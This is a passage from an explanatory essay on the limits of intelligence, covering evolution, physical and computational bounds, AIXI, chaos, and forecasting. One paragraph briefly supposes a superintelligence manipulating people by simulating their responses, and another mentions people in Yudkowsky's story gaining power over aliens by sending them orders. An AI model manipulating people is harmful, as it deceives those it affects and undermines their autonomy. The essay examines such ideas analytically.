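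The case that humans are already close to the best possible is stronger for forecasting than for persuasion. Elections depend partly on chance, which limits every forecaster, however intelligent. We have no comparable way to work out the limit for persuasion. The best human persuaders show what people have managed so far, but if a machine did clearly better, we would learn that they had been well below the limit.

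The claim also depends on which tools the team may use. If the team may use the best AI available, it can always match the AI by copying its answer, and the claim becomes trivial. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this by specifying simple tools, so their prediction could turn out to be wrong.

Even where people are near the limit, a small remaining advantage can be decisive when a task is repeated many times. Suppose human traders are right 50% of the time on a series of even-money bets and nobody can ever do better than 52%. A machine that reached 52% would be barely better on any single bet. But after 10,000 independent one-dollar bets, it would be about $400 ahead on average, with a standard deviation of about $100, so it would almost certainly have made money.

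AI's economic effects so far don't show how close human minds are to the limit of intelligence. Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* notes that AI now solves open problems in mathematics while most people's daily lives have changed little. Some writers conclude that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. Others blame obstacles such as the way institutions are governed. Both explanations predict the slow change we see.

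### What larger brains would cost

If greater intelligence were possible and useful, we might expect evolution to have produced it. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, argues that no mind can be good at everything, because improving it in one respect must make it worse in another. He asks what evidence we have that people aren't already at the maximum. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a related argument from the No Free Lunch theorem and gives savants as an example.

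*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post written in reply to them, accepts that brains face such trade-offs but says that most of the costs are biological:

- A larger brain needs more energy and produces more heat.
- A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, which can't get much wider in a species that walks upright.
- Smaller, more tightly packed neurons seem to help with complex information, but ours are already near the size at which they start to fire at random.
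- Nerve fibres carry signals slowly, so distant parts of a very large brain would take too long to communicate.

A machine's size isn't limited by a birth canal, and its owners can give it more power. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. Machines have drawbacks too, and according to the blog post, brains still do some tasks more efficiently than supercomputers because they do so many things at once. But a limit that evolution reached with 20 watts is weak evidence about what is possible with five million times as much power.

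Hoel's trade-offs between abilities are also hard to find in ordinary people. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others (the general factor), and the savants' pattern is rare.

The trade-offs that do exist may even be evidence that minds better than ours are possible. Evolution selected people for reproducing in small groups, where being liked can be a better strategy than being right. If no mind can be good at everything, a machine could give up some social skills and be better at science as a result.

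In Deutsch's own account of human evolution, innovation was so rare in prehistory that hardly anyone benefited from it in their lifetime, and human brains evolved because they helped people preserve the knowledge of earlier generations. If that is true, natural selection never favoured brains for being good at discovery, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were the best possible at it.

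### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes three forms that a mind far above ours could take. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform anything that exists today. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, in the way that people are smarter than other animals.

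Speed is the easiest improvement on human minds to argue for. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Signals travel at up to 120 metres per second in nerves and millions of times faster in optical fibre. These ratios don't translate directly into speed of thought, because a brain has billions of neurons working at the same time. In Bostrom's more modest example, a simulated human mind running 10,000 times faster than a biological one could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

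The case for a collective superintelligence rests on how cheaply AI models can be copied and run. Genewein and colleagues list copying and shared experience among the advantages of digital intelligence that grow with computing power. A surgeon can't pass on ten years of training to a student in an afternoon, but a company that has trained a model can run as many copies as it has computers for. They calculate that if effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year for a decade, then for every copy we can run today, we could run more copies than there are people on Earth. Even if spending doesn't increase, they expect the cost of a fixed amount of AI work to fall by a factor of four each year. Work that costs $1 billion today would then cost a little under $1,000 in ten years.

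These figures extend current trends, which may not last. Unlike the members of a human team, copies can also all have the same blind spot, and asking more copies won't reveal it.

Neither of these forms needs a better way of thinking than ours, so both could exist even if Chollet is right that human minds are close to the best possible. Deutsch's universality doesn't rule them out either, since it concerns what a mind can think, not how fast it thinks or how many copies of it there are.

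Deutsch rejects the idea that a mind could be better than ours in quality. This form of superiority is the hardest to argue for because we know of no mind that has it. Chimpanzees show that a mind can lack something that it would not gain with more time. Deutsch would say that humans have already crossed that gap and that there are no more to cross.

But Bostrom argues that any one of the three forms could in time invent the technology to create the other two, so all three have the same reach in the long run. This is close to Deutsch's view of people and their tools. If a better way of thinking exists, a large enough population of fast, ordinary minds might find it by studying minds.

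## Limits that physics, logic and computation set

Minds that are faster, more numerous or better designed than ours must still run on physical hardware, and physics and mathematics limit what any hardware can do. Genewein and colleagues list such limits to argue that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. They add that we can rarely tell from these limits whether it could do a particular thing, such as stop people from ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

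### The ultimate laptop

Four physical limits come up most often:

- No signal travels faster than light. Light needs about 0.04 seconds to cross a computer the size of the Earth, and an ordinary processor gets through about 85 million cycles in that time.
- Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, which depends only on the temperature.
- Bremermann's limit is an estimate of the fastest possible computation, about 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram of matter.
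- The Bekenstein bound is the most information that a region of a given size and energy can hold. Black holes reach it.

The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculated what a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre could do at these extremes. He notes that critics accused Bremermann of misreading the uncertainty principle, so he starts from a later theorem. A system with energy *E* needs at least a time of πħ/2*E* to change from one distinguishable state to another, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. If the whole kilogram is available as energy, the most operations it can perform per second is

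$$\frac{2mc^2}{\pi\hbar} \approx 5.4 \times 10^{50}$$

which is only about four times Bremermann's figure. This "ultimate laptop" would hold about 10³¹ bits.

The laptop Lloyd describes would be impractical, because all of its matter would have to turn into energy and its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. It would also have to remove its errors as heat. Even with one error per ten billion operations, it would take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the power output of the Sun. Lloyd says there is no guarantee that anyone will ever reach his limits, although small quantum computers already flip bits as fast as the energy they use allows. For a computer made of ordinary matter that stores about one bit per atomic nucleus, he puts the maximum at around 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

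Computers of Lloyd's day performed about 10¹⁰ operations per second. He calculated that if their speed and memory kept doubling every two years, they would reach the limit in 250 years, and he thought it "highly unlikely" that the trend would last so long. A century of such doublings would improve them by a factor of about 10¹⁵, leaving them short of the limit by a factor of 10²⁵. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the laws of physics about how capable machines will be in 2100. The cost of chips and power stations will constrain them long before these physical limits do.

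### What the brain's 20 watts would allow

Landauer's minimum is the physical limit that people most often apply to the brain. It equals *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, 310 K, this is

$$1.38 \times 10^{-23} \times 310 \times 0.693 \approx 3 \times 10^{-21} \text{ joules}$$

If the brain spent all of its 20 watts (20 joules per second) on erasing bits at the minimum cost, it could erase

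$$\frac{20}{3 \times 10^{-21}} \approx 7 \times 10^{21} \text{ bits per second}$$

For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how fast a computer would have to be to perform the brain's tasks. He measures speed in floating-point operations per second, where each operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. He finds 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible, thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

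The Landauer figure is about seven million times 10¹⁵, but a brain on the same power might not be able to do seven million times as much, because an arithmetic operation consists of many simpler logical steps, each of which may erase something. Adding two 32-bit numbers and keeping only a 32-bit answer loses at least 32 bits, and an ordinary circuit may lose far more. If each operation erased 1,000 bits, for example, 20 watts would allow 7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.

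A computer could also do arithmetic without erasing anything. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so anyone who knows the output can recover the input. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs, and the gate has lost information. Landauer showed that only steps that lose information must use a minimum amount of energy. As Lloyd recounts, Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer could perform any computation using only reversible steps. Landauer's minimum therefore applies only to erasing information, but real computers can't avoid it entirely because they have to erase their errors.

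Carlsmith uses the Landauer calculation only as a rough upper bound, and doesn't consider it conclusive. His other estimates come partly from counting signals between neurons, which can also mislead. He points out that someone who applied the same method to a V100 computer chip might count one operation per transistor per clock cycle and get 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, although the chip actually performs about 10¹⁴.

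The V100 cost around $10,000 in 2020, so hardware within Carlsmith's range was already on sale, though he warns that the software to match a brain might be very hard to create. The chip draws up to about 300 watts, so each operation uses a billion times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. Even if every operation had to erase 1,000 bits, engineers could cut the chip's energy use by a factor of a million before reaching the limit.

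### Questions that no program can answer

Logic sets limits that faster hardware can't remove. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

Suppose someone had written such a program, called H. We could use it to build another program, D, which takes any program as input and uses H to check whether that program would stop if given its own text. If H returns "stops", D runs forever, and if H returns "runs forever", D stops. When D is given its own text, H's answer is about D itself, and D does the opposite. H is wrong whichever answer it returns, so it can't exist.

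The proof doesn't rule out answering the question for a particular program. A program that counts to ten and exits obviously stops. But some short programs are very hard to judge. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first that isn't the sum of two prime numbers. Proving whether it stops would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been unable to prove or disprove since 1742.

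Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems (1931) set a similar limit on proof. If a set of axioms is consistent and rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, and a computer can list the axioms, then there are true statements about numbers that nobody can prove from them. One is the statement that the axioms are consistent. Mathematicians can add axioms, but the theorems then apply to the larger set.

These results limit a superintelligence, but they give people no advantage over it unless human thought does something that no computer can. The physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer can simulate, though Genewein and colleagues describe the opposite assumption as widely accepted. On that assumption, people and machines face the same limits, which still leave plenty of mathematics that both could do.

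### Hard problems and ordinary ones

A computer could in principle solve many problems that would take it far too long in practice. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) describes the best-known example as a puzzle with *n* on/off switches and a list of rules. Each rule mentions at most three switches, as in "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is off, or switch 3 is on". The task, called 3-SAT, is to find a setting of the switches that obeys every rule. Checking a proposed setting is quick, but with 100 switches there are about 10³⁰ settings to try.

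P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. If they are, polynomial-time methods exist for the switch puzzle and for thousands of scheduling, routing and design problems. Most researchers believe the classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

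Even if they differ, that only implies that the worst puzzles of each size are hard. Suppose 100 switches divide into ten groups of ten, and each rule involves switches from only one group. A solver can then handle each group separately, which takes at most 10 × 1,024 = 10,240 trials instead of 10³⁰. Real problems seldom divide so neatly, but many have structure that a good program can exploit. Industrial solvers routinely handle puzzles of this type with hundreds of thousands of switches.

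People also rarely need a perfect answer. A delivery company may never find the shortest route between 5,000 addresses, or be able to prove that a route is the shortest, but a route 1% longer is fine. Genewein and colleagues make the same point about superintelligence. Approximate methods often do well with far less computation than the worst-case bound suggests, so we can't use the bound to predict how well a machine would do at the tasks we give it.

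The bounds matter much more when someone has deliberately made a problem hard. A secret key of 256 random bits has about 10⁷⁷ possible values and no structure to exploit, so greater intelligence would not improve the odds of guessing it. If an ordinary computer at body temperature erased a single bit for each key it tried, trying them all would take nearly three trillion times the energy the Sun will emit in its lifetime. A quantum computer would need about 10³⁸ steps, still far too many for any machine now in prospect. But this protects the key only against guessing, and an attacker might instead find a flaw in the cipher or trick an employee into revealing the key.

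### A limit that may have fallen

Many of the limits in complexity theory are conjectures, unlike the halting and incompleteness theorems. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that the time needed to solve the switch puzzle grows exponentially with the number of switches in the worst case. Hundreds of later papers have assumed it to show that other problems are hard.

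On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the exponential time hypothesis, and Anthropic published a separate refutation by a Claude model hours later, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026). OpenAI says that Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, confirmed its proof. People still need to check that the statement Lean confirmed matches the paper's claim. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are leading an independent review. P versus NP will remain open whatever they find, because OpenAI's algorithm is faster than exponential but not polynomial.

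Even if the proof is valid, it would not make any practical puzzle faster to solve. Dias and Lima assumed it was valid and asked how many switches a puzzle must have before the new method beats trying every setting. The answer depends on a constant that OpenAI didn't state. If the constant is 3, the general version needs more than about 10¹²⁵ switches, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. They also traced the constants through a version of the proof for puzzles with few rules per switch, which guarantees an improvement only when the number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits.

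Other conjectures were disproved in the same weeks, according to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026). One was that the work of finding three numbers in a list of *n* that add up to zero must grow essentially as *n*². Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams found a method that takes about *n*^1.9992 steps. For a list of a million numbers, that saves about 1% of the steps, before counting any overheads.

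A forecaster could therefore go wrong by treating a conjecture as a permanent barrier to AI, since it may turn out to be false, or by expecting a practical revolution if it is refuted.

### How the ideal learner works

Physics and logic limit what any machine can do, but they don't describe the best possible mind. The most developed attempt to describe such a mind is AIXI, the ideal agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score.

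AIXI starts with every computer program that could be generating its observations and rewards, and weights them as the score weights environments, so a program of *L* bits gets a weight of 2^(−*L*). Suppose it has seen twenty ones in a row. A 10-bit program that prints ones forever fits, and so does a 15-bit program that prints twenty ones and then zeros. AIXI favours the shorter program by 2⁵ = 32 to 1. If the next digit is a zero, it rules out the shorter program and keeps the longer one. This method is called Solomonoff induction, after Ray Solomonoff, who devised it in the 1960s.

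To choose an action, AIXI considers every plan up to some time horizon, including how it would respond to each thing it might observe. For each plan, it calculates the total reward that each surviving program predicts, multiplies that reward by the program's weight, and adds up the results. It takes the first action of the plan with the highest sum, observes what happens, and starts again.

AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore. If an untried lever might give rewards for the next thousand rounds, then giving up one round to test it can be the plan with the highest expected reward. AIXI stops testing once it is sure enough about the lever that another test would not increase its expected reward.

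Solomonoff also proved a limit on how often such a predictor can go wrong. In a simple version, the predictor guesses the next digit in a string of zeros and ones by choosing the digit with more weight behind it. Whenever it is wrong, the programs that predicted the wrong digit had at least half of the weight, and they all drop out. The weights add up to at most 1 at the start, so after *m* mistakes no more than 2^(−*m*) is left. But the program that really generates the string never drops out. If it is *K* bits long, its weight is 2^(−*K*), and so

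$$2^{-K} \le 2^{-m}, \quad \text{which means} \quad m \le K$$

The predictor can therefore make at most 1,000 mistakes in a world with a 1,000-bit description, however long that world lasts. When the world involves chance, Solomonoff's bound limits the expected sum of the squared gaps between the predicted and true probabilities to (*K* ln 2)/2, which is about 347 for the same 1,000 bits.

Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI is optimal on average over all computable worlds, so other agents may do better in some of them. For example, if a world begins with two identical doors and one of them is deadly, AIXI may open the deadly one, while an agent that always chooses the left door may survive. A specialised program could also beat AIXI on a particular set of tests.

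### Objections to AIXI

The most obvious objection to AIXI is that nobody can build it. It would need to know what every program will output next, including programs that run forever without producing anything, and the halting problem rules that out. Genewein and colleagues reply that some algorithms approach AIXI from below and are guaranteed to improve with more computation, though they concede that the brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of computation for steady gains. They also argue that training a very large network to predict text can count as a limited approximation of AIXI, but they call this argument neither complete nor conclusive.

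The weights also depend on the programming language, or reference machine, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Any general-purpose language can imitate any other using a fixed translation program, so the lengths differ by at most a constant. But if the translator is 300 bits long, a weight can change by a factor of 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. A machine that only predicts would recover, since the limit on its mistakes rises by just 300. A machine that acts might not recover, because its early beliefs can stop it from collecting the evidence that would correct them. For example, if a world in which opening any door is fatal has a very short description in its language, the machine would never open a door, and so would never discover its mistake. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of language may matter in practice, and suggest collecting as much varied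 data as possible.

AIXI also can't represent itself. It considers only worlds that a computer could simulate, and no computer can simulate AIXI, so none of its hypotheses contains an agent like it. It might sell the copper in its own power cable without foreseeing that this would shut it down. Genewein and colleagues point to a 2025 extension of the theory in which the agent is part of its world and reasons about other agents like itself.

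A fourth objection is that an average over all computable worlds is irrelevant to ours. The reply is that narrowing the set would require strong assumptions about which worlds to keep. That is a fair defence of AIXI as a theory, but it helps forecasters little, because it leaves open how much of AIXI's advantage would remain in a world where learners already know some physics and have limited computing power.

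### Ceilings below the theoretical one

AIXI shows that there is a top to one formal scale of intelligence, but progress could stop far below it. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, complains that people sometimes assume an intelligence explosion would end only at the limits of intelligence itself, and then treat the resulting AI as all-knowing or perfectly rational. He lists several ceilings that it might reach:

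- Intelligence itself has limits. Even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments, and could lose a game in which its opponent started with a large advantage.
- Resources are finite. With the best possible hardware and algorithms, a civilisation in our solar system would still have one star out of the galaxy's 200 billion.
- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
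- The best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than some other algorithm running on the same hardware.
- The available training data may leave out what a system needs to learn some skills.
- The AI that starts the process may have flaws that stop it even earlier.

Propeller aircraft had a ceiling of the fourth kind. Their top speed rose for decades and then levelled off below the speed of sound, because a propeller loses efficiency as its tips approach that speed. The speed of light is also a limit, but it is nearly a million times higher, so an engineer who knew only that limit could not have predicted the top speed of propeller aircraft.

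Early progress wouldn't reveal the ceiling either. In the simplest model that Ord uses, a capability *A* with a ceiling *A*<sub>max</sub> grows at a rate of

$$k\left(1 - \frac{A}{A_{\text{max}}}\right)$$

where *k* is the rate it would have with no ceiling. If the ceiling is 100 times today's level, the growth rate now is 99% of *k*. If it is a million times today's level, the rate is 99.9999% of *k*. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to tell these apart. By the time growth had visibly slowed to half its original rate, the system would already be halfway to its ceiling.

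If AI scores levelled off, the scores alone wouldn't show whether the limit was one of neural networks or of intelligence itself. Jet engines showed that an earlier limit on aircraft speed came from the propeller. It may similarly take a different kind of algorithm to find out which limit AI has reached.

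## What more intelligence cannot do without data and time

A machine could be far below every limit on intelligence and still gain little from becoming more intelligent, because most tasks also depend on other things, such as data and time. Suppose a patient has one of two equally common diseases with identical symptoms, and only a blood culture can tell them apart. A brilliant doctor may think of the test sooner than an ordinary one, but the culture takes two days to grow for either of them, and until the result arrives each has a 50% chance of guessing right.

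In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, discusses the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a result improves if we add intelligence and change nothing else. The idea comes from economics, where an extra worker adds little to a farm that is short of land. Amodei lists five factors that can limit what intelligence achieves: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the intrinsic complexity of some systems, constraints that people impose (such as laws), and the laws of physics. He expects intelligence to find ways around most of them over time. He guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

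A simple formula shows why he doesn't expect more. If a project needs *W* years of human thinking and *n* experiments, one after another, that take τ years each, then a researcher who thinks *s* times as fast as a person finishes in

$$T = \frac{W}{s} + n\,\tau$$

If a project requires one year of thinking and nine one-year experiments, a person needs ten years to finish it, and a machine that thinks a million times faster still needs nine. To do much better, the machine has to use fewer or quicker experiments, and most of the disagreement is about how far intelligence makes that possible.

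### Physics from a falling apple

On the most optimistic view, a good enough mind would need hardly any data. In Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), people with an average IQ of 140 receive pictures from another universe, encoded in flickering stars. The pictures contain about four million bits each and arrive ten years apart. After a few of them, physicists have worked out much of how the other universe behaves. Yudkowsky then claims that an ideal reasoner with a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still rank the theory below Newton's.

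The amount of raw data is not an obstacle. One bit of evidence can rule out at most half of the remaining probability, but a single 640 by 480 pixel webcam frame has over seven million bits, and physicists can write down their laws in far fewer. But Yudkowsky also notes that a bit provides no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with, and the main objection to his claim depends on that point.

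It comes from a computational physicist, titotal (2023), in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* Newton's law holds that all masses attract one another, yet two falling apples move side by side and don't visibly approach each other. If each weighs 0.1 kg and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is

$$\frac{6.67 \times 10^{-11} \times 0.1 \times 0.1}{0.5^2} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{-12} \text{ newtons}$$

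The gravitational attraction between the apples would move each one about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an error, which doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times as hard. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between two objects in the 1790s, but he needed a purpose-built balance, a ball of about 160 kg and a cage to keep out draughts.

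The webcam would show that apples accelerate downwards, but that has many possible explanations. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. To prefer Newton's explanation, the machine would have to assume an unseen object about 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in the picture. General relativity is even harder to infer, because scientists needed precise astronomical observations to tell it apart from Newton's theory.

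Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, makes the objection precise. To compare general relativity (*R*) with the simple theory that things fall at a constant acceleration (*C*), we multiply the odds before seeing the frames by how much better one theory predicts them:

$$\frac{P(R \mid \text{frames})}{P(C \mid \text{frames})} = \frac{P(R)}{P(C)} \times \frac{P(\text{frames} \mid R)}{P(\text{frames} \mid C)}$$

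Both theories predict the same pixels, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose general relativity takes 100 more bits to describe than the simple theory. Under Solomonoff induction's weights, it starts out about 10³⁰ times less likely, and it remains so after three frames or three million.

Yudkowsky's claim is true of a reasoner with unlimited computing power, but only because such a reasoner has every computable theory on its list before it sees the first frame. titotal reads him as also claiming that the machine would find the theory fairly likely, and shows that the frames give it no reason to. A machine with limited computing power would also need a reason to pick this theory out of the countless others that fit.

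A summary of the story, quoted in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, makes the weaker claim that people could deduce something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames. This is much closer to the truth, but one or two frames are slightly too few. Two frames give a speed, three give an acceleration, and a fourth is needed to check that the acceleration is constant.

Neither writer shows how much is still undiscovered in the data people already have. That question matters more in practice, since titotal accepts that no real AI would be limited to a couple of pictures. People have made at least one large discovery of this kind. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory, but nobody explained why until Einstein did in 1915. A better reasoner might have needed much less than 56 years. But even in Yudkowsky's story, people gain power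 over the aliens by reading their physics papers and sending orders to their laboratories.

### How far ahead anyone can predict

Someone who knows the laws and has good data may still be unable to predict what happens next. A system is chaotic if small differences in its state grow exponentially. If the error in our first measurement is δ, it grows to δ*e*^(λ*t*) after a time *t*, where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ, which happens after

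$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

The length of a useful forecast grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, so each tenfold improvement in precision adds the same number of days. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, the error growth rate λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. Measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely would then add (ln 1,000)/0.35, or about 20 days of useful forecasts. Measuring it a million times more precisely would add about 40.

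*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), a post for AI Impacts, argues from this that some skills have a low ceiling for any mind, however intelligent. The group's *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. Most people learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly as children, so no machine can do better. In chess, machines had a lot of room to improve on the best human. Pinball also has a low ceiling, in its case because the ball's path soon becomes unpredictable. According to *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. An error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks after 12 bounces, and measuring the position a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces.

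Real weather may be less predictable than the formula implies, because small whirls of air become unpredictable faster than large storms do. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, gives an example based on the work of the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air in each box as uniform. Suppose that it gives good forecasts for seven days. Halving the size of the boxes removes some error, but the errors that remain are at a smaller scale and grow twice as fast, so the forecast gains only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and so on:

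$$7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + \dots = 14 \text{ days}$$

On this account, even infinitely small boxes would only double the range of the forecast. Nobody has proved that the equations of fluid motion behave this way, but detailed simulations suggest a similar limit. Selz and Craig (2026) report in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that tiny errors upset even the largest weather patterns after about two weeks. This effect dominates only once measurement errors fall to about a tenth of their present size, so better measurements should still improve forecasts until then, but much less afterwards.

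Selz and Craig also tested six AI weather models. Five learned to forecast from data instead of solving physical equations, and the sixth combines a conventional equation solver with a neural network. Such models can make accurate forecasts, but none of the six reproduced the effect correctly. Some made the atmosphere seem more predictable than it is. In others, small errors grew quickly, but only because of numerical noise, which in some cases disappeared on a different type of processor. Forecasters therefore couldn't use these models to find out how far ahead weather is predictable.

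Machine learning can forecast simpler chaotic systems well. Gilpin (2023) compared 24 forecasting methods on 135 of them and found predictions that stayed accurate for up to two dozen Lyapunov times (one Lyapunov time is 1/λ). Errors grow about 26 billion-fold over that period, so such a forecast has to start from an extremely precise description of the system. Such precision is conceivable for a few equations on a computer but not for the atmosphere. The blog post *How chaotic is chaos?* argues that many claims of this kind are overstated, because a learned model always has small errors that also grow.

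Chaos also leaves some things easy to predict. Next July in Paris will almost certainly be warmer on average than January, even though nobody can know now whether it will rain there on a given day that month. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might predict such averages better than we do, but in some chaotic systems the averages also change unpredictably.

### Predicting people

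Human brains may be partly chaotic too. AI Impacts reports that where neurons behave chaotically, their Lyapunov time is usually less than a second. Even a perfect copy of someone's brain would then soon stop matching the original in those respects. Heninger and Johnson think this would make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people by simulating their responses. That seems right for plans that depend on exactly what a person will say on a particular day, but most manipulation doesn't need such detail. For example, a swindler who sends out letters about a lost inheritance only needs to know that some fraction of people will answer.

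*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) provides better evidence about how well anyone can predict people's lives. Matthew Salganik and colleagues gave researchers data on more than 4,000 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables covering each child's life from birth to age nine. One hundred and sixty teams used the data to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The best models explained about 20% of the variance in grades and in material hardship, and only about 5% in the other four.

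Those percentages correspond to small reductions in error. A model that explains a share *R*² of the variance has a typical error of √(1 − *R*²) times the error from guessing the average for everyone. An *R*² of 20% reduces the error by about 11%, and an *R*² of 5% reduces it by less than 3%. The most elaborate models also did only slightly better than a simple regression with four variables.

This is good evidence that more sophisticated methods added little to this dataset. But a few thousand families is a small sample for a machine-learning model, and the survey may have missed what mattered most, so the result doesn't establish that children's lives are unpredictable. Germans Savcisens and colleagues (2023) later trained a model on richer data, registry records of about six million people in Denmark, and it predicted early death clearly better than earlier methods. Ian Lundberg and colleagues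 (2024) interviewed 40 of the families in the original American study and concluded that we should expect many life outcomes to remain hard to predict even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

AI has done better at forecasting public events. In September 2026 the Hindustan Times reported that an AI had for the first time won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a tournament on a forecasting website. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not forecast meaningfully better than trained people. It is hard to say whether this result proves them wrong, because that depends on what counts as "meaningfully" better. A forecaster can win a tournament by a small margin, and a large margin may not be possible.

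Suppose that an event has a 70% chance of happening, given all the available evidence. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who says 60% will score 0.22 on average, and a perfect forecaster, who says 70%, will score 0.21. Nearly all of the first forecaster's score comes from uncertainty that more intelligence can't remove. New evidence could reduce that uncertainty, which is why someone who has read a prime minister's resignation letter can predict the resignation better than a much cleverer forecaster who hasn't.

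### A simulation of returns to intelligence

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk, who works on machine learning at the drug company Pfizer, tried to quantify how much intelligence speeds up discovery. Luuk defines intelligence more narrowly than usual. If two systems have the same knowledge and computing budget, the more intelligent one is the one whose hypotheses pass experimental tests more often.

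In the simulation, an agent has a pool of untested ideas, of which a fraction *r* would lead to progress. With probability β, the agent picks the best idea available. Otherwise it picks one at random. Its chance of picking a productive idea is therefore

$$\beta + (1 - \beta)\,r$$

Luuk sets β to 0.1 for a "regular" agent and to 0.9 for a superintelligent one. Both agents take equally long to run a test. If half of the ideas are productive, their chances of making progress are 0.55 and 0.95, so the superintelligent agent progresses 1.7 times as fast. If one idea in a hundred is productive, the chances are 0.109 and 0.901, and it progresses 8.3 times as fast. As productive ideas become rarer, the ratio approaches 9 (0.9/0.1).

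Luuk ran six scenarios 100 times each and recorded how long the agents took to make every discovery within their reach:

| Scenario | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge in place, no added useless ideas | 22 | 12 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge in place, many useless ideas | 98 | 13 | 7.5 |
| Digital, little knowledge | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with compulsory approvals | 146 | 52 | 2.8 |
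| Physical, little knowledge | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with compulsory approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

An agent can be much faster than another and still take a long time. The superintelligent agent has almost the same advantage in the physical scenario as in the digital one, but takes about 93 times as long, mainly because each physical test takes 100 times as long. Between the first two rows, the speed-up rises from 1.8 to 7.5 because useless ideas slow the regular agent down, while the superintelligent agent's time barely changes.

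We can learn little about real machines from the size of the speed-ups, because Luuk limited them to a maximum of 9 by setting β to 0.1 for the regular agent and 0.9 for the superintelligent one. With 0.01 for the regular agent, the maximum would have been 90, and in his runs with weaker agents the speed-up reached 82. These values aren't based on measurements of people or any AI system. He also finds that a perfect agent is only 2% to 12% faster than the superintelligent one, but β can't exceed 1, which is only 11% more than 0.9.

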